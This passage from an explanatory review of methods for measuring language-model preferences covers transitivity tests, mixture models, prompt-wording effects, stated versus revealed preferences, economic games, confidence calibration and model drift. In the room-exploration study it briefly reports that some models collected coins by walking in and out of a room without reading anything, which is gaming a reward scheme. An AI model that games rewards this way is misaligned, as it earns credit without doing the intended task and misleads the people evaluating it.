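Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering could produce these choices if the noise has the same distribution for every item. The test doesn't rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues gave each item its own σ. The example with items A, B and C shows that such a model can violate strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless write that all random utility models satisfy it, and they cite Mazeika and colleagues' scores as an example of the approach they reject.

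*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that weak transitivity holds when the noise is independent and identically distributed. It uses dice with different averages and very different spreads to show that weak transitivity can fail otherwise.

Cycles would be stronger evidence against a single scale, because separate noise levels can produce them only by chance. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But each task has 19,600 sets of three, so one example is little evidence of how often cycles occur. Their table of controlled results reports the shortfalls and a measure based on Bradley–Terry's exact prediction, and separate noise levels can affect both.

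### Fitting a mixture

Their alternative is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each time the model makes a choice, it draws one of up to five orderings. With ordering k, it picks at random with probability α_k and otherwise follows that ordering's scores θ:

P(i over j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)

Here σ is the logistic function. Each ordering is coherent, but the combined choices can contain cycles, just as combined votes can when each voter is consistent. A mixture is also a random utility model in the broad sense, with noise correlated across items.

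To test for overfitting, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The improvements were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The researchers didn't compare the mixture with a single ordering that has separate noise levels, which might also explain the improvements.

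The number of orderings also doesn't match the violations very well. The effective number below is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads out:

| Model and task | Excess shortfall, in points | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 4.1 | 1.00 |
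| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, moral dilemmas | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, city populations | 1.7 | 2.99 |

In three of these cases the mixture fit found only one ordering, but the violations of strong transitivity were large. Something other than a mixture of orderings, likely unequal noise, probably caused them. The count of 4.89 is also uncertain, because the fitting method became less reliable with five orderings in tests on simulated data.

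Several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering of the 50 cities by population put Denver 41st, but two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, put it third. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items. They applied the same method to human answers on the moral dilemmas and found a clearer split. An ordering with 59% of the weight favored protecting children and pregnant women, and one with 26% favored protecting doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the first.

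### When the purpose of the question changes

A model can also rank items differently because it is asked for something different. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models each make 20,000 choices between pairs from a list of 200 films, then computed Bradley–Terry scores from the choices. All eight preferred critically admired but little-seen films to box-office hits without critical recognition. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the critically admired film in 66% of these matches, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 did so in 88%, the highest.

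Four models also answered the question in different wordings: which film they preferred, which they liked more, or which was closer to their taste. The rankings were similar, with average rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Repeating the whole experiment with one wording gave average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models, so these rewordings changed the rankings about as much as a new run did.

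The fourth wording asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, and the correlation with the other rankings dropped to between 0.26 and 0.31. Jee and Shaw expected a difference, and it is coherent, since a person's favorite film may be a poor choice for a family evening. But it means that a scale is specific to the purpose of the choice. In the token game, too, the thresholds of several models depended on who would receive the tokens.

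The film rankings were also much more consistent than those in Chawla and colleagues' tasks. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of sets of three films formed a cycle. Random choices would produce 25%, and simulated choices from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores produced 16% to 20%. The simulated rate is higher partly because the simulation adds random upsets to close matches, whereas Jee and Shaw ran the models at a temperature of 0. The fitted scores predicted 69% to 83% of the choices on held-out pairs, or 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy possible given how consistently each model repeated its own answers. One ordering therefore describes a model's film preferences fairly well, as long as the purpose stays fixed.

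### What a threshold means when orderings are mixed

If a model does switch between orderings, two correct thresholds can fail to be comparable. Suppose half of its choices follow the ordering gamble, voucher, 9 tokens, from best to worst, and the other half follow voucher, 9 tokens, gamble. It then chooses the gamble half the time, whether the alternative is the voucher or the tokens. An experimenter who measured both thresholds would conclude that the voucher is worth 9 tokens, but the model would always choose the voucher over the tokens because both orderings rank it higher.

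A single threshold also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose that in the token game a model follows one ordering in 60% of its choices and takes the sure payment whenever it is at least 7 tokens. In the other 40% it follows a different ordering and takes the sure payment only when it is at least 12 tokens. The share of sure choices is then 0% up to 6 tokens, 60% from 7 to 11, and 100% from 12. The curve crosses 50% between 6 and 7, so the threshold read from it is about 6.5.

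If the weights change to 45% and 55%, perhaps because of a slight change in wording, the crossing jumps to about 11.5, although neither ordering has changed. The area under the curve is more stable, rising from 8.5 to 9.25. But neither ordering switches at 8.5 or 9.25, which are averages over the model's choices. A user who asks once gets the behavior of one ordering or the other.

Choices at a single level can't reveal a mixture, because a 60% share could come from a model that wavers between two close options or from one that follows one firm ordering 60% of the time and another the rest. Across all levels, a mixture produces a curve with a plateau between the two orderings' switch points, at a height equal to the first ordering's weight. Averaging over answer order can also create a plateau, so the experimenter should plot each order separately. If the plateau remains in both, it's better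 to report its height and the two switch points than a single threshold.

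## Checking thresholds against other questions and against behaviour

A threshold is repeatable if the same measurement gives the same number again, and valid if that number reflects what the experimenter claims to measure. For example, a model that always answers B, whichever option B stands for, gives perfectly repeatable answers that don't reflect its preferences. More repeats would narrow the interval around the threshold without making it valid. To test validity, the experimenter needs a second measurement that should agree with the first, such as a different question about the same quantity or a situation in which the model has to act.

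### A different question about the same value

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

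If one set of values lies behind both answers, the experimenter can calculate the second from the first. Suppose a model says that the person would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B, and the listed prices are $300 and $450. Flight A leaves the person $100 better off and flight B $50, so B would have to be $50 cheaper. In general, the price change for B should be

(v_B − q) − (v_A − p)

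where v_A and v_B are the maximum prices, and p and q are the listed prices of A and B.

Each model answered 300 questions 15 times each, always in a fresh context. Ford and colleagues compared the two routes on 48 pairs of offers per model. They counted a disagreement when the 95% interval around the difference excluded zero, and a reversal when the two routes clearly favored opposite offers. They also fitted the best single set of values to all of a model's answers and measured the error that remained. The last column shows this error for hotels, as a percentage of the price:

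| Model | Disagreements | Reversals | Remaining error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.9% |

Qwen had the fewest disagreements but the largest error. Its answers probably varied so much from call to call that few differences were statistically clear, so few disagreements do not prove that a model is consistent. For flights and apartments, the remaining error was only 1.6% to 6.1% of the price, and most disagreements would not change which offer the person should take.

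Ford and colleagues also compared a direct question about two offers, A and B, with a chain of questions that went from A to an intermediate offer and then to B. The price changes along the chain should add up to the direct answer. They did not in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the model. For every model, these disagreements were less frequent than those between the two kinds of question compared earlier. In a small extra test with four pairs, chains of 8 or 16 steps gave larger errors than chains of two.

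The study used a single wording for each kind of question. Rewording alone can change a price a lot, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The same check works for forced choices. If an experimenter measures certainty equivalents of 8 and 9.5 tokens for two gambles, the model should usually pick the one worth 9.5 when it chooses directly between them.

### How noise alone can separate two measurements

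Economists have made this comparison with people since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble, and also state what each gamble is worth to them. They pick the safer gamble more often than their stated values imply. Many researchers took this as evidence that people have no stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) points out that stable preferences can produce the same result if one procedure is noisier than the other.

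Suppose a chooser values a gamble at exactly 9 tokens and the alternative is 10 tokens for sure. In direct choices the transition width is 1, so the chooser takes the sure payment 73% of the time. The chooser's stated values for the gamble are less noisy, with a width of 0.25, so 98% of them are below 10. The two percentages differ by 25 points even though the preference is the same.

Pooling can even put the two percentages on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose 60% of a group value the gamble at 9.8 tokens and the other 40% at 12. If their choices have a width of 1, the group chooses the sure 10 tokens 38% of the time. If their stated values have a width of 0.1, 53% of those values are below 10. The same can happen when one model is given different wordings of a prompt.

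O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of percentages are possible under stable preferences, then re-examined 323 earlier experiments and 424 more from two recent papers. In 70% to 80% of these experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the 323 and 12% of the 424 were statistically distinguishable from stable preferences.

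The second set recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, and they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings. Choices were the more cautious measure in about half of the groupings and valuations in the other half. A rejection could also mean that the normality assumption is wrong.

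Researchers testing a language model should therefore fit a separate threshold and transition width for each procedure and compare the thresholds. But noise of this kind doesn't explain the disagreements that Ford and colleagues found, because they compared average dollar amounts, and errors that are equally likely in either direction cancel in an average.

### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

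A model's choices between described outcomes may also fail to predict what it does when an outcome depends on its own work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with seven models. The researchers first fitted scores to each model's choices in four domains: lives saved by religion, lives saved by country, lives saved by animal species, and political policies. The scores were very good by the usual standards, predicting held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Saving more members of the same group almost always scored higher (average rank correlation 0.9998).

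Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two texts from each pair in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

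The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. Larger gaps between the two outcomes didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference.

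The researchers ran other comparisons to check that the judges could detect better work:

- Adding an appeal to make a great effort won 76.8% of comparisons, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.
- Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" won 61.2%, with a clear effect in 10 combinations.
- Attaching a harmful outcome to success, such as models are trained to avoid supporting, won only 40.5% against a prompt with no outcome.

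The percentages leave out ties, and only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison had a winner. The result therefore rules out an effect nearly as large as that of the appeal for effort, but it could have missed a difference of two or three points. The models may also not have believed the sponsor was real. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the writing, so the models were not simply ignoring the sentence about funding. However, a trained aversion to particular causes could have produced that drop without any general ranking of outcomes.

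### Whether models choose what they say they prefer

Whether a preference changes the quality of a model's essay is a demanding test of that preference. A more direct test is which task the model picks when it has to do the task it picks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models write their choice on the first line of the answer and then carry it out.

One of their experiments is a ladder in which the level is the amount of work. The model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures, and the amounts doubled up to 80 or 160. Three of the tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, like inventing metaphors. For each model and task, Wang and colleagues fitted

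P(shorter version) = σ(a + b · log₂ T)

where T is the length of the shorter answer in text tokens. They then compared the areas under the curves over the range of lengths that the model had produced. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The gap grew with a model's score on a general index of ability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason. Among the nine that didn't reason, it was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

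In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. For the other 20, the researchers let models write about anything, then had a language model write questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all other types and avoided requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types was usually more than 600 points on the Elo scale. At a gap of 600 points, the top type would be chosen over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

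Models' free writing therefore agrees with their choices of which questions to answer, which is good evidence that the two-option format alone doesn't produce those choices. But a model generated the leisure questions and people wrote the others. Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions, so some of the preference for leisure questions could be a preference for better writing.

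The study has no condition in which models choose without having to do the work, so it can't show whether the obligation changed any choices. In the third experiment, on professional tasks, the software cut off answers at 300 text tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose. Position bias was large for several models. When Wang and colleagues excluded the worst cases, the tendency of more capable models to be more consistent weakened for the questions and was no longer significant for the professional tasks.

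Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared stated preferences with behavior directly. They asked three Claude models open questions about what they would like to discuss, 100 times for each of three wordings, and extracted the favorite topics. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. They then put each model in a text environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read. One room had letters on the model's own favorite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Every session started with a tour to show the model what each room offered.

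When the models could explore freely, Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its favorite topics and about 2 in each of the other rooms. Sonnet 4 read 9.8 on its favorites and 2 to 3 elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took only 26% of its letters from its favorite room, compared with 25% for random choice.

Tagliabue and Dung then added coins. In one condition, entering the favorite room cost 20 coins and entering the critical room cost 2. In the other, entering the favorite room earned 2 coins and entering the critical room earned 20. The table shows the average number of letters read in each:

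| Model | Favorite room, costs 20 | Critical room, costs 2 | Favorite room, earns 2 | Critical room, earns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 kept to its stated preference under both schemes, though only barely when the critical room paid more. With entry fees, both Sonnet models still read slightly more letters in the favorite room than in the critical room, but they switched to the critical room when it paid more. Each figure averages just ten sessions, and the environment had problems. Both Sonnet models often got stuck in loops, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. Some models found that they could collect coins by walking in and out of the critical room without reading anything. The prompt also gave no use for the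 coins, so it isn't clear what a reasonable exchange rate would be. Stating a use for the coins and varying the entry fee in steps would give a threshold for how much a model will pay for its favorite topics.

The results on action conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different kinds of behaviour. In the writing competition, choices between outcomes didn't predict how well a model worked. This is the strongest evidence of the three studies, because it comes from thousands of comparisons with controls that worked. In the other two studies, a model's free writing or stated interests often predicted which task or room it picked. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that Slama and colleagues (2026) similarly found that preferences predicted the donation advice models gave and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.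 An evaluator who has measured how much extra work a model will accept to avoid a tedious task can use that threshold to predict which task the model will pick, but has little basis for predicting how well it will do the task it didn't want.

### Choice tests compared with games

When a decision affects someone else, a model's choices in a simple test may not carry over to a situation in which several goals compete. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open models fifteen choice tests. Ten were established instruments from economics and psychology, such as dividing money between oneself and another person, and the researchers designed the other five. The same models also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed:

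- In the public goods game, contributing tokens costs the player something but raises the pair's total earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of their tokens if they don't contribute enough together.
- In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

Abels and colleagues used one formula for the value of an outcome in the tests and in the games. Leaving out a constant, it is

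U = θ_m · [(1 − θ_a) · X + θ_a · Y] − θ_eq · |X − Y| + θ_env · E

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weight θ_m is for money, θ_eq for equality and θ_env for the environment. The altruism parameter θ_a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. The probability of an action rises with its value according to a precision parameter β. With two options, this is the logistic curve again, with s = 1/β. The fit also includes lapses and, for the games, short-sighted planning, discounting of later rounds and a habit of repeating the last action. Without these terms, a model that plans badly could look selfish.

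In the tests, all three models had an altruism of about one half, so a token for the partner counted as much as one for themselves. In the games, their altruism was close to zero. If contributing a token costs a model 0.5 tokens and gives the partner 0.8, the model should contribute with an altruism of one half but keep the token with an altruism of zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games, and in the common-pool game it was almost zero for all three models.

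Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from the tests to predict the last round of each game, when planning ahead no longer matters. Every model earned more for itself in every game than the tests predicted. The prediction errors for the partner's payoff and the environmental outcome varied more. In the common-pool game, for instance, even a selfish player benefits from leaving some of the stock alone.

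The gap may exist because the tests and games described the environment differently. Some of the tests used real causes, such as retiring European emission permits, while the games counted environmental effects in abstract units. The models may also have learned from published research how a generous person answers the well-known tests. Parameters fitted to one game kept some of their predictive value in the others, so the game results are not arbitrary.

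The researchers also told the models what to value, using 24 written profiles. The fitted weights matched the instructions fairly well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests, but they could still be far off for a single profile. When the models were told to value only the environment, its weight should have been 1. It was 0.95 in the tests, 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. Anyone who uses a test to check that an agent has adopted its user's priorities should therefore also check its decisions in the kind of situation where it will act.

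### Whether a difference in confidence marks a difference in ability

For a comparison of confidence between models to be valid, a model that says it can answer a question should be more likely to get it right than one that says it can't. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using 20 models and six sets of questions covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model answered yes or no to whether it could solve each problem, and they compared these answers with its results.

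The first analysis of the yes/no answers used a statistical model in which each chooser has a continuous impression of a question's difficulty and says yes when that impression passes its own cutoff. On factual questions, the 20 language models largely shared one impression of difficulty and differed mainly in their cutoffs. For example, on a set of general-knowledge questions, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the underlying impressions. Two language models with different confidence thresholds may therefore agree on which questions are hard and differ only in how readily they say yes.

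Moran and Whiting then used Kendall's τ to measure whether the more confident model in each pair did better on each question. This correlation is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if there is no connection. It averaged 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, slightly above chance. Most of the effect comes from pairs in which one model is better overall. A weak model that always answers no will look well calibrated beside a strong model that always answers yes, although neither model's answer depends on the question. Among models with similar accuracy, the connection disappeared on all but one set of questions.

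The exception was a second set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. The connection appeared mostly in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, where the median was 0.129. Many reasoning models had solved the problem before saying whether they could, so their confidence reflected the result of an attempt. Such confidence can be useful to a user, but producing it takes as much computation as answering the question.

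Moran and Whiting also asked selected models for the same judgment 20 times and compared each model's share of yes answers with the average judgment of the whole group. The group's average better predicted whether a model answered correctly in six of seven tests. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUC was 0.750 for the group's average and 0.622 for the model's own share of yes answers.

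Their design uses only yes/no answers, which are open to the biases that forced choice is meant to remove. Graded confidence might also contain more information than a yes or no. A simple program that counted features of the models' reasoning, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted correctness better than the models' own judgments on three of the six sets. Still, the results are a good reason to calibrate each model's confidence before routing a question to whichever model sounds more confident.

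### The same model name on a different date

A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a threshold measured in March may not apply to the model users reach in September. Huang counts the model version, the request settings and the date of the calls as part of the measured system. Experimenters should use identifiers that include a release date where the company offers them. Tagliabue and Dung did so, ran all 90 sessions within eight days, and published the logs.

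To check whether a model has changed, the experimenter can save a few exact prompts near the threshold and send them again later. Suppose the threshold in the token game moves by half a token and the transition width is 1. The share of sure choices at the old threshold then changes from 50% to about 38% or 62%. Detecting this change four times out of five takes about 250 repeats on each date, while running the whole ladder on both dates takes almost 700 calls per date to detect the same shift. If the model answers directly and its logits are available, one call per prompt is enough, because an unchanged model should give the same logit difference on both dates, apart from small numerical noise.

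For a model that switches abruptly, saved prompts need to be on both sides of the switch point, as close together as possible. If the model switches at 9.5 tokens, saved prompts at 9.4 and 9.6 would reveal any shift in the switch point of more than a tenth of a token.

The experimenter's software can also change the answers, as Won and colleagues found when they queried Opus 4.8 through two different clients. Before attributing a shift between two dates to the model, the experimenter should check that the client, system prompt and default reasoning effort were the same on both.
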